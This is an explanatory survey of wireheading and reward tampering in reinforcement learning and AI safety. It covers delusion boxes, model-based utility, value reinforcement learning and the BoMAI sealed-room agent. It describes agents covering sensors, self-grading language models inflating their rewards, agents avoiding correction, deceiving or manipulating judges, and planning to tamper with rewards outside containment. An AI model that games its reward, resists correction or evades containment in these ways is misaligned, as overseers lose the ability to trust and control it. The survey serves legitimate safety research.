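# Restricting an agent's state representation to prevent wireheading

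## Wireheading and what an agent's state representation contains

Wireheading is a failure in which an artificial agent gains reward by interfering with the computation or observation of that reward, instead of doing its task. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might drape a cloth over its own camera. One family of remedies restricts what the agent can represent, on the theory that an agent cannot make plans about its camera, its grader or itself if it has no way to describe them. A related proposal makes the agent avoid drastic changes to certain features of the world.

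Most of this work is set in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical score. At each time step, the world is in some *state* (such as where the robot and the dirt are) and the agent picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Some agents also have a *world model*, a component that predicts what follows from an action. These agents can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one with the highest predicted total reward. Agents without a world model learn to repeat more often the actions that scored well before.

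In a real machine, a sensor registers the state, and code, often trained on human judgments, turns the reading into a number. The sensor, the code and any such judgments make up the *reward channel*. Textbooks usually leave this channel out and treat reward as a function of the state. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish the *intended reward*, which depends on the true state, from the *implemented reward*, which depends only on an observation. Training uses only the implemented reward.

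The word "wireheading" comes from neuroscience by way of science fiction. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats, which then stimulated themselves compulsively. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), the rats even forgot to eat and sleep. Larry Niven's stories gave the name "wirehead" to people who stimulated their own brains in the same way. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, traces *wirehead* to that usage but defines it as a hardware hacker or an expert in local-area networks.

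### Hacking, gaming and tampering

*Reward hacking* is the wider class, covering any exploitation of a flawed reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a generalisation of wireheading. Much reward hacking involves no interference with anything. One example is the boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test worlds on grids of at most ten by ten cells. The boat gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, so it can collect as much by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile as by sailing round the track. The code worked as written, but the designers had specified the wrong reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward gaming, and keeps the term reward tampering for interference with the process that computes the reward. Gaming calls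 for a better-specified reward, whereas wireheading, according to Africa and Ting, calls for architectures in which agents do not and cannot come to control their reward signals.

Everitt and colleagues classify tampering by where the agent interferes. *Reward-function tampering* changes the function itself, through its code, its stored parameters or the human feedback that trains it. They illustrate it with a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One tile holds the reward for a rock and another the reward for a diamond, and each value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. The designer wants only diamonds in the goal area. An ordinary reward maximiser does best by setting both values to +1 and then pushing in every rock and diamond it can find.

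In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the reward function unchanged but falsifies its inputs. In another version of the same world, the agent sees only four tiles and can visit a cell that adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then standing at the goal area. A hypothetical self-driving car in the same paper finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

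Authors disagree about which of these to call wireheading. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses the term only for rewriting the source code of the reward function, and lists feedback tampering and input tampering separately. *AIXIjs* (2017), the write-up of a JavaScript demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, applies it to control of the reward signal, the sensors or both. Its example is a tile that lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reading carries a reward of about 10<sup>16</sup>. The broader usage is more useful here because rewriting the reward function and covering a camera both break the link between reward and task.

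Input tampering is hard to define because someone must first choose which features of the world are relevant to the task. When an agent holds a picture up to its camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the relation between the whole state of the world and the camera's image has not changed. Everitt and colleagues observe that the agent has instead changed the relation between the image and the facts that the task is about.

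How strong is the pull towards tampering? Africa and Ting prove a small result. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that one action, available in every state, always yields an observed reward of 1, and that no honest action yields more than some average $r < 1$. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the weight below 1 that the agent gives to each step relative to the step before it. Tampering for ever is then worth

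$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that takes one honest step and then does as well as possible gets at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Tampering therefore yields at least $1 - r$ more. This lower bound doesn't depend on the discount factor, so even a completely short-sighted agent has a reason to tamper.

The proof depends mostly on the assumptions that tampering is free, perfect and always available. Everitt and colleagues point to a deterrent that the proof leaves out. If the agent and the reward function share the same observations, an agent that falsifies them also loses information it may need to earn reward. This deterrent disappears if the reward function has a separate camera.

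Experiments bear the incentive out, at least on a small scale. In the tomato-watering gridworld of Leike and colleagues, each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward counts the plants that look watered. A bucket in one cell, once over the agent's head, makes all of them look watered. The researchers trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket. They collected high reward and did badly on a hidden count of the plants that were in fact watered. (The researchers dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so the result describes training that succeeded on its own terms.)

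In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the same worlds to language models as text, with no training on the task. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points of observed reward and 3.41 of hidden reward, a gap consistent with exploiting the bucket. Its observed score was still far below the maximum of about 55. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures. When they trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, the gap between observed and hidden reward widened. But they ran that training on other gridworlds, including the boat race, so the result is evidence about reward hacking in general and only weak evidence about tampering.

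Africa and Ting ran a cleaner test of tampering during training. They had two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters do simple tasks and grade their own answers, and in one condition the grade was the reward. In that condition, Llama-3.1-8B's reward on one-sentence summaries soon reached about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. With an external grader, both were near 0.20. Some of the inflation is overconfidence, because self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on reward, compared with 0.92 when they determined it. Tampering in this experiment was about as easy as it can be, because the model only had to write down a high number.

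### Where a restriction can go

An agent's *state representation* is the set of variables or internal activations that it uses to describe its situation, make predictions and choose actions. A *feature* is one component of that description, such as the position of a ball or one direction in the activations of a neural network. People specify *hand-designed* features before training, while *learned* features come out of training on raw or lightly processed data. The tomato-watering agents had both kinds. Their input was a grid of numbers, one per cell, in a code that the researchers chose. That input went into two layers of 100 artificial neurons, whose features were learned during training.

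Designers can restrict such a description in four places, and proposals that sound alike often differ in which one they pick.

The most direct restriction is on what the agent observes. Another gridworld by Leike and colleagues has a shortcut across a tile that carries a 30-point penalty when a supervisor is present and no penalty when the supervisor is away. The supervisor is present half the time, and the agent can see when. A2C and Rainbow both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. If the supervisor is hidden from the agent, the shortcut loses 15 points on average, while the long route loses only about ten in step penalties, so a reward maximiser always takes the long route. Removing that one observation fixes the behaviour, but only while the agent cannot infer the missing fact from everything else it sees, and capable agents are good at that. Çağatan and Zhao left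 goals, rewards and safety rules out of their prompts, and the models still inferred from the layout of the grid that tiles marked L were lava.

Designers can also restrict what the world model can represent. Even if the agent receives images of its own camera housing, it will not predict a gain from any plan that relies on tampering with the camera if its model has no variable for the camera and no rule for what covering it does.

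Restricting the inputs to an agent's goal or penalty does not restrict what the agent knows. The agent may know everything about its sensors, while its goal takes as input its estimate of the mess in the room instead of the camera image. Similarly, a penalty may count changes only in a chosen list of features. The choice of features affects what counts as a change. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant part of the environment under one representation and a constantly changing one under another. A penalty on change would ignore the fan under the first representation and count its motion under the second.

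Finally, the state representation includes whatever information the learned activations carry. Nobody writes the features of a large trained network by hand, so knowledge about the reward channel may not sit in any labelled place. A designer has to find and remove that knowledge or train the network not to hold it. Amodei and colleagues suggested "adversarial blinding", which takes the second approach.

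### A robot, five messes and a camera

The cleaning robot that closes its eyes also comes from Amodei and colleagues. Adding numbers to the example makes it easier to see what each restriction does. Suppose the room has 5 messes and the robot has 10 steps. In each step, the robot can either clean one mess or cover its camera. After each step, it loses 1 point for every mess visible to the camera.

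If it cleans, 4 messes remain after the first step, then 3, 2, 1 and none, for a total of −10. If it covers the camera at once, it loses nothing and scores 0. Now suppose that the goal counts actual messes. Cleaning still scores −10. Covering the camera and doing nothing else leaves 5 messes on the floor for 10 steps, which makes −50. (Covering first and then cleaning blind, if the robot can manage that, comes to −15, so the cover is a wasted step.)

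What a planning robot does depends on what its model holds and what its goal reads:

| World model | Goal reads | Predicted score, cleaning | Predicted score, covering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible messes only, learned from experience | Visible messes | −10 | 0 | Covers |
| Visible messes only, hand-written, with no effect for covering | Visible messes | −10 | −50 | Cleans |
| Actual messes and the camera, hand-written | Actual messes | −10 | −50 | Cleans |
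| "Messes" read straight off the image, no camera, learned | "Messes" | −10 | 0 | Covers |

The robot in the top row has no concept of a camera. It has learned only that one action lowers the count by one and another sets it to zero. A covered camera and a clean room are the same state in its model, and it takes the shortest route to that state. Leaving the camera out of its state representation does not protect the channel. Leike and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their bucket, asking how an agent is supposed to know that the bucket only transforms its view and is not a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once.

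In the second row, the deletion does help. The designer wrote a model in which only cleaning changes the count, so covering the lens looks useless. But the model is wrong, and the robot can find that out. If a cloth ever falls over the lens, the count drops from 5 to 0, and a robot that updates its model from experience learns that covering the lens lowers the count. Çağatan and Zhao found an unplanned case of an agent behaving safely because it misunderstood its environment, a gridworld where one tile may switch the agent off and a good agent does not try to prevent that. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure, about the maximum, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch tile for an item to collect. Restricting a world model is meant to produce this effect deliberately.

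The hand-written model of actual messes gives the right answer for a sounder reason. It includes the camera and the fact that covering it changes the image but not the floor. If the camera variable is removed and the robot estimates messes directly from the image, the robot covers its lens again, as the bottom row shows. The goal is still nominally "messes", but that variable now counts only visible messes. Removing the camera from the model can therefore keep one agent from wireheading but lead another to do it.

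All four robots plan, but wireheading doesn't require planning. A2C and Rainbow have no world model, and both found the bucket. A learner without a world model might keep only a running average score for each habit it has tried. If it covers the camera by accident and scores 0, where cleaning had scored −10, training makes covering more frequent. The learner doesn't represent cameras, rewards or deception, and it makes no plan that restricting a world model could block. In principle, even a policy that takes no input could learn to cover the lens on its first step.

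Two questions remain. The first is whether restricting what an agent represents prevents wireheading, both in agents that plan and in agents that only repeat actions that were rewarded. The second is whether people can specify such restrictions for capable systems, whose environments contain far more than five messes and a camera.

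## Goals defined over the agent's own world model

The robot with the hand-written model of actual messes left its camera uncovered because its goal depended on the state of the floor. An agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn its model, so its designer has to define a goal over variables that do not exist yet. Work on this problem grew out of a thought experiment about agents that can overwrite everything they see.

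### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) defines a *delusion box* as any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. At each step, the agent picks an ordinary action and a small program, and the box runs that program on the world's output before the agent receives it. The initial program leaves the output unchanged.

The agents in the thought experiment are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer could run such an agent, but it wouldn't fail for lack of intelligence, so if it did something its designer didn't intend, the fault would probably lie in its goal. Ring and Orseau compared four goals.

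A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observations. If it has a box that can alter those observations, it programs the box to report a reward of 1 forever. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let $p$ be its confidence that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ on average, and not using it is worth at most $1 - p(1-\bar r)$. The agent therefore uses the box by the time $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

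A goal-seeking agent earns a single point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the point loses half its value with each step of delay. This agent uses the box if faking the evidence is quicker than reaching the goal. If three fake observations would be enough and actually reaching the goal takes ten steps, the agent uses the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly, uses the box to produce a sequence of observations that the agent can always predict.

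Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can, and a box that plays back the agent's own program cannot provide new information about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them, and their case for the knowledge-seeker covers only an idealised version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment. The knowledge-seeker is also a poor template for a useful machine, since a cleaning robot needs to do more than study the room.

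A deluded agent may still be harmful. If other things in the environment can alter its code, an agent that has set its reward to 1 could lose that reward. Ring and Orseau argue that, under certain conditions, the best policy for such an agent is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to delude itself, which it could reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

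### Utility computed from inferred variables

The agents that use the box are all scored on inputs that the box has altered. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes scoring an agent on what it infers about the world instead.

The agent begins with a training period, in which it explores and builds up a history $h$ of actions and observations. From this history it infers a model. Among all candidate programs $q$, it picks the one that best combines fit with brevity,

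$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q \; P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-|q|},$$

where $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would have produced the history and $|q|$ is the program's length. The model is typically a set of variables with rules for how each one depends on the others. Some of these variables may correspond to nothing that the agent observes directly.

The designer has written the goal beforehand, as a specification. Hibbard's example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", with text, photographs or recordings to identify John Smith. When training ends, a matching algorithm looks for the variables in the learned model that fit the specification and ties the goal to them. The utility of a history is then an average over the internal states $z$ that the model considers possible:

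$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

Here $u_q$ is the specified goal, expressed in the variables of the model $q$. From then on, the agent plans to maximise the discounted sum of $u$.

One of Hibbard's examples is small enough to follow in full. The world has three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which change at each step by the rules

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1},$$

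except that $s$ comes out reversed 1% of the time. ("Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.) The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It can switch on a delusion box that replaces both readings with values of its own choosing. Its goal is to guess, at every step, the value of the variable it cannot observe.

The agent first has to discover that such a variable exists. Without interference, the two readings repeat in a seven-step cycle, which two true-or-false variables could not generate by themselves. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, so something outside the agent must have kept advancing while the box was on. The shortest model that explains all this has three hidden variables, and in it the box changes only the readings.

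At each step, the agent's expected utility is its probability of guessing $r$ correctly. With the box off, it can always be right, because $r$ is the value that $s$ had one step earlier. With the box on, it has to calculate $r$ from old readings, and each step has a 1% chance of a reversal it cannot see. After a hundred steps with the box on, its best guess would be right about 66% of the time, and this keeps falling towards 50%. The agent predicts this loss with its own model, so it leaves the box off. In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to predict a variable that it can observe but that may change at random on every fourth step. Its utility averages 0.875 with the box off and 0.5 with the box on.

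These results are compatible with those of Ring and Orseau, because Hibbard's utility depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent therefore takes into account that it switched the box on, and stops treating the box's readings as evidence. This design restricts the inputs to the goal but not the world model, which still includes the box.

The examples favour the design in some respects. The agent's actions have no effect on the three variables, and its only task is to guess one of them, so its success depends almost entirely on observing accurately. A cleaning robot would value its camera less directly, as a means of cleaning well. Hibbard also notes that the argument requires some randomness in the world. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations, so using the box would neither help nor harm it.

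The design depends heavily on an accurate model, as Hibbard (2013) accepts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer for models that are generally inaccurate, but a model can predict every observation correctly and still lack the variable that the designer cares about. The robot that read "messes" directly from its camera image could predict exactly what it would see after covering the lens, but its model did not represent the actual messes in the room.

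### When the designer cannot read the model

Hibbard assumed that algorithms for matching specifications to learned models would be available, and did not discuss how they would work. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) make this step their main objection. The agent computes its utility itself, so its utility function must take its internal representation of the world as input. A designer who can't tell which of a neural network's activations stand for John Smith's health will find it very hard to write a function that rewards good health. Vague goals such as making people happy are hard to write down in any representation. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids both difficulties because the designer only has to give rewards.

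Defining goals over states instead of observations is also not enough by itself to prevent wireheading. A full description of the world includes the condition of the agent's sensors, and Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function over states that assigns the highest utility to any state in which the reward sensor is stuck at its maximum. To be safe, the function has to ignore the part of the state that describes the sensors, which again requires someone to know which part that is.

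One suggested way around this for opaque states is a utility function that cuts the state description into short overlapping windows, scores each window by the same rule and adds up the scores. If the sensors occupy only a few windows, tampering with them can change the total only slightly. But this works only if the representation is laid out roughly like the real world and the designer cares about every part of the world more or less equally. Neither condition seems likely to hold for a trained network.

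### Reward as evidence about the goal

Everitt and Hutter's own proposal, *value reinforcement learning*, is meant to keep the convenience of reward without giving the agent an incentive to fake it. A person or other judge looks at the state $s$ and issues a reward equal to the state's true utility, $u^*(s)$. The agent doesn't know $u^*$. It sees only the output of its reward sensor, which it may have altered, and treats that output as evidence about which utility function is the true one.

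The agent needs two sets of beliefs. One, called $B$, is the usual equipment of a planner: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of then observing reward $r$. The other, $C$, gives each candidate utility function $u$ a probability $C(u)$ of being the true one. It implies a second prediction of the reward, $C(r \mid s)$, which is the total probability of the candidates that assign value $r$ to state $s$. After seeing reward $r$ in state $s$, the agent updates its beliefs about the goal to $C(u \mid s, r)$ and estimates the state's utility as

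$$\hat u(s, r) = \sum_u u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r).$$

The value of an action is the average of this estimate over the states and rewards that the agent expects to follow:

$$V(a) = \sum_s \sum_r \hat u(s, r)\, B(r \mid s)\, B(s \mid a).$$

Without further restrictions, this agent wireheads as readily as any other. After observing $r$, it keeps only the utility functions that assign $r$ to the current state, so its estimate of the state's utility is always $r$. Maximising $V$ is then the same as maximising reward.

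Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. The program can lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. The evidence then makes it certain that losing is worth +1, so it assigns its own defeat a value of 1.

The remedy is a rule about which actions the agent may consider. For every state that an action might lead to, and for every possible reward, the two predictions must agree:

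$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

The rule requires the reward the agent predicts to match the reward an accurate sensor would show, given the agent's current beliefs about its goal. If the chess program plans to lose and tamper with its sensor, it predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the goal give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule excludes the action.

| Action | Value with no rule | Allowed by the rule? |
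|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position, sensor intact | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor intact | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | No |

Let $\bar u(s) = \sum_u u(s)\, C(u)$ be the average utility of a state under the agent's beliefs before it sees any reward. The theorem is that, for an agent limited to such actions, the value of an action reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_s \bar u(s)\, B(s \mid a).$$

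The agent chooses actions for their effect on the world, judged by its current beliefs about the goal, rather than for the reward it will observe. It can still learn from the reward, because the rule only requires that its beliefs after seeing the reward equal, on average, its beliefs before. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

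An agent could instead maximise the reduced formula directly, updating $C$ after every reward. Its goal would then change slightly at each step, which would give it a reason to prevent its own future learning.

The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work. It assumes that at least one action satisfies the rule, and that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is intact. Under these assumptions, the agent has no incentive to tamper with its sensor, but it still might. For example, the chess program may reach the neutral position and jam its sensor at 0, because an intact sensor would have shown 0 there anyway. To rule out tampering altogether, Everitt and Hutter also assume that agents don't damage their sensors by accident.

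This partly answers the opacity objection, because the designer only has to compare two probabilities that the agent computes, and no longer has to find the sensors in the agent's representation. To obtain the beliefs in $C$, Everitt and Hutter suggest putting the agent in a few situations where the designer is sure that the sensor is intact, recording the rewards that it predicts, and solving a set of linear equations for the probabilities of the utility functions. However, the candidate functions still take the agent's internal states as input. If none of the candidates captures what the designer wants, the rewards cannot identify the right one, and the paper leaves open how to choose the candidates.

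A toy experiment supports the mathematics but doesn't test these harder steps. It had 20 states, which combined five situations with four conditions of the reward sensor: intact, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The agent could move to any state. An ordinary reinforcement learner always picked a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered the probabilities of ten utility functions from two well-chosen states with intact sensors. Under most settings, the rule allowed it only states in which the sensor worked.

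### Rewards computed from histories and from beliefs

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare Hibbard's idea with a remedy that needs no model. A *history-based* reward depends on everything the agent has done and seen, rather than on its latest observation alone. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, the reward function can check whether the agent has followed that policy, and give reward only if it has. In the gridworld where an agent can tape fake diamonds to its view, such a function would reward an agent for stepping up once, moving right and then stopping, but not for visiting the tile that makes fake diamonds.

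A history-based reward function reads only the outward record, so it makes no demands on the agent's internal representation, but it is too hard to design. Everitt and colleagues point out that anyone who can write down the exact behaviour to reward could program that behaviour directly. To be useful, the function would have to recognise success achieved in ways nobody had planned, using a record that the agent may have partly falsified. It also does not stop the agent from replacing the function itself.

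A *belief-based* reward is calculated from the agent's *belief state*, the internal summary of past experience that the agent uses to predict what comes next. The belief state could be a table of probabilities or the activations of a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. Observations affect the reward only through their effect on the belief state.

This approach works only if the belief state contains the facts that the task is about. A model trained to predict observations will track a fact only if that fact may affect a later observation. The diamond world meets this condition because, if the agent tries to add a fifth fake picture, all the pictures disappear and its view clears. Remembering where the real diamonds are therefore improves the model's predictions, even while fake ones cover the agent's whole view. If the fakes were permanent, and nothing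 the agent saw afterwards depended on the real diamonds, tracking them would not improve its predictions.

The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly, so the opacity objection applies fully here too. If the function misreads some belief states, the agent can earn reward by getting into them, which is a form of reward hacking. A function that interprets the belief state correctly may also stop doing so when the model is retrained. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that records 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, the model might record the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

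An agent may have a reason to resist retraining if it foresees that its later choices would no longer serve its present goal. Designers can address this by having the agent plan as if its current model would make all its future choices. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no incentive to influence its future models if the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. They leave open whether designers can train agents to have readable beliefs.

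### Easy and hard wireheading

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem arises when an agent predicts the reward it will receive and maximises that prediction, so any plan to take over the system that issues the reward scores very highly. The solution is for the agent to score plans with its current utility function. It then uses that same function to evaluate any plan to adopt a more generous one, and usually gives such a plan a low score.

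Everitt and colleagues analyse the same design under the name current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. They test it on the rocks-and-diamonds world, with a function that mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent walks past a user, who corrects the function. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current function would last forever has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Solving the easy problem can therefore make an agent resist correction, unless the designer also controls how the agent plans for changes to its reward function.

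Scoring plans with the current reward function does not by itself solve the delusion box problem, because an unmodified function will still return the maximum reward when its input images are faked. Model-based and belief-based goals address this. Combining them with current-RF optimisation removes the incentive to tamper with either the code or the sensors, provided the designer can read the model.

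The hard problem arises when the goal depends on a person's judgment, because the agent can then do well by deceiving or manipulating that person. Value reinforcement learning doesn't address this, because its theorem assumes that the judge issues a reward equal to the state's true utility. An agent that flatters or threatens the judge corrupts the reward before it reaches any sensor.

Model-based goals have the same weakness if they refer to what people want. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) points out that an agent rewarded for satisfying human values would have a motive to make those values easier to satisfy. It proposes judging future outcomes by the values people hold before the agent acts. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) gives a later version of this proposal, which compares how people would rate the same events before and after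 an action, and gives the action a value of 0 if it has raised the ratings by changing the raters. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that this would prevent such actions in the future.

Demski sees a more general solution in Paul Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents. The present supervisor evaluates each plan, so a plan to brainwash the supervisor needs approval from someone who hasn't yet been brainwashed. This has the same structure as the solution to the easy problem, with a person in place of the utility function. But a capable agent considers far more plans than anyone could inspect, and it expresses them in a world model that the supervisor may be unable to read. In practice, a learned imitation of the supervisor would have to evaluate the plans. The imitation may differ from the real person in important ways, and it can't judge a plan based on science that the supervisor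 doesn't understand.

One recent argument is that human pride already works like approval-direction. Suppose a man admires an honest friend and takes pride in being honest himself. He could trick her into thinking well of him, and he may be sure she would never find out. The trick would win her approval later, but the friend he imagines while planning it is appalled, so he usually drops the idea. If this account of pride is right, a general intelligence can have motives of this kind. However, the account doesn't explain how to build them into a machine. The man's imagined friend may also come to approve of things the real one would not.

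## A boxed agent whose models of the outside world are costly

Model-based goals depend on someone connecting the goal to the right part of the agent's model. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) avoids that step by keeping an ordinary reward, which a person types in. The safety of its theoretical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), depends on the room the agent runs in and on its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to candidate world models before it has any data. The prior favours models in which changing the outside world cannot bring the agent more reward.

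### The sealed room

BoMAI's computer is in the wall of a sealed room. At each step, it shows a text on a screen, and a human operator replies with another text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts $m$ steps. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets 0 for every remaining step.

In episode $i$, BoMAI maximises the expected reward of that episode alone,

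$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\right],$$

which it calculates with the single most probable world model. Any plan to gain power outside has to go through the operator, who can do nothing outside until the door opens. By then the operator has given all the rewards for the episode, so the plan gains BoMAI nothing. The operator isn't there as a safeguard. A person can judge work, such as a research proposal, that no one knows how to score automatically.

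This argument requires a room that no information can leave. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage to block electromagnetic signals. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside, though Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining.

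### Two models that fit the same evidence

The room makes plans that involve the outside world useless, but BoMAI has to learn this, and its experience may not be enough. When the operator types a reward, the computer stores it in a memory cell. BoMAI's reward is the number the operator types in one possible world model, and the number the cell ends up holding in another. If nobody has ever altered the cell, the two models fit the evidence equally well.

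However, the models lead to different plans. Under the stored-number model, BoMAI's best plan might be to trick the operator into starting a process after leaving that sets the cell to its maximum.

A Bayesian learner compares two models by multiplying the ratio of their prior probabilities by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two models. Here the second ratio stays at 1, so the comparison depends only on the prior probabilities.

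### Charging models for memory

Each of BoMAI's candidate models is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and it writes predicted observations and rewards on a third. It also has two tapes for working memory. One has only $\ell$ cells and the other is unlimited. During an episode, the machine can move only along the short tape. Between episodes it can use the unlimited one, but it cannot output any predictions. The prior probability of a model $\nu$ falls with the length of its short tape:

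$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

To predict what the operator will type, a model has to track the room, which can be in only a limited number of states. The outside world also changes during the episode, but those changes cannot affect the room before the episode ends. The model can therefore leave its representation of the outside world unchanged during the episode and update it afterwards on the unlimited tape.

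The stored-number model has to output a reward during the episode, and that reward depends on what the operator does after leaving. It must therefore simulate the departure and the tampering before it outputs the reward, using the short tape that already has to hold its simulation of the room.

Suppose this takes ten extra cells and $\beta$ is 0.1. Other things being equal, the stored-number model starts out ten billion times less probable than its rival. The gap remains as long as their predictions agree.

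BoMAI can still learn a lot about the outside world, such as how a cancer treatment works. The prior penalises only models in which an action changes the outside world and that change affects a reward in the same episode. The designer doesn't have to list forbidden features, such as the memory cell.

Unlike the cleaning robot's hand-written model of visible messes, the model that BoMAI's prior favours is true as long as the room stays sealed, so further evidence doesn't undermine it. The designers still have to choose by hand where the boundary between inside and outside lies, and build a room that matches it.

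### What the theorems guarantee

The intelligence result depends on a human mentor, separate from the operator, who sometimes chooses BoMAI's actions for a whole episode. The more BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has a limited amount to learn, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero. Cohen explains in his forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) that a person does the exploring because the information-seeking agents he had considered would try killing everyone to check whether it earned reward.

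If BoMAI's expected reward per episode is below what the mentor would earn, the gap shrinks to zero over time with probability 1. This requires BoMAI's prior to assign a probability above zero to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy. The prior must also have finite entropy, which means that BoMAI's initial uncertainty is finite. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than any human, but they don't prove it.

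For the safety result, they define a world model as *benign* if whatever it treats as the reward in an episode does not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. An agent is *asymptotically unambitious* if, from some episode onwards, it always plans with a benign model and so has no incentive to influence the outside world. The theorem is that

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode onwards, BoMAI's model is always benign}) = 1.$$

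The proof combines two results and an assumption. BoMAI's model eventually becomes accurate about the consequences of what BoMAI actually does. If $\beta$ is small enough, the model also probably ends up using no more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues' *space requirements assumption* is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one, so BoMAI's model probably ends up benign.

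How small does $\beta$ have to be? The proof guarantees a failure probability below $1/c$ if the true model's prior probability is more than $c$ times that of all the models with longer short tapes combined. With this prior, the ratio is

$$\frac{p\,(1-\beta)}{\beta},$$

where $p$ is the share of the prior that goes to the true model's program, leaving memory aside. To guarantee a failure probability below 1%, $\beta$ must be less than about $p/100$. If $p$ were one in a million, each extra cell would make a model a hundred million times less probable. For a program that describes the whole world, $p$ would be far smaller, and nobody knows its value.

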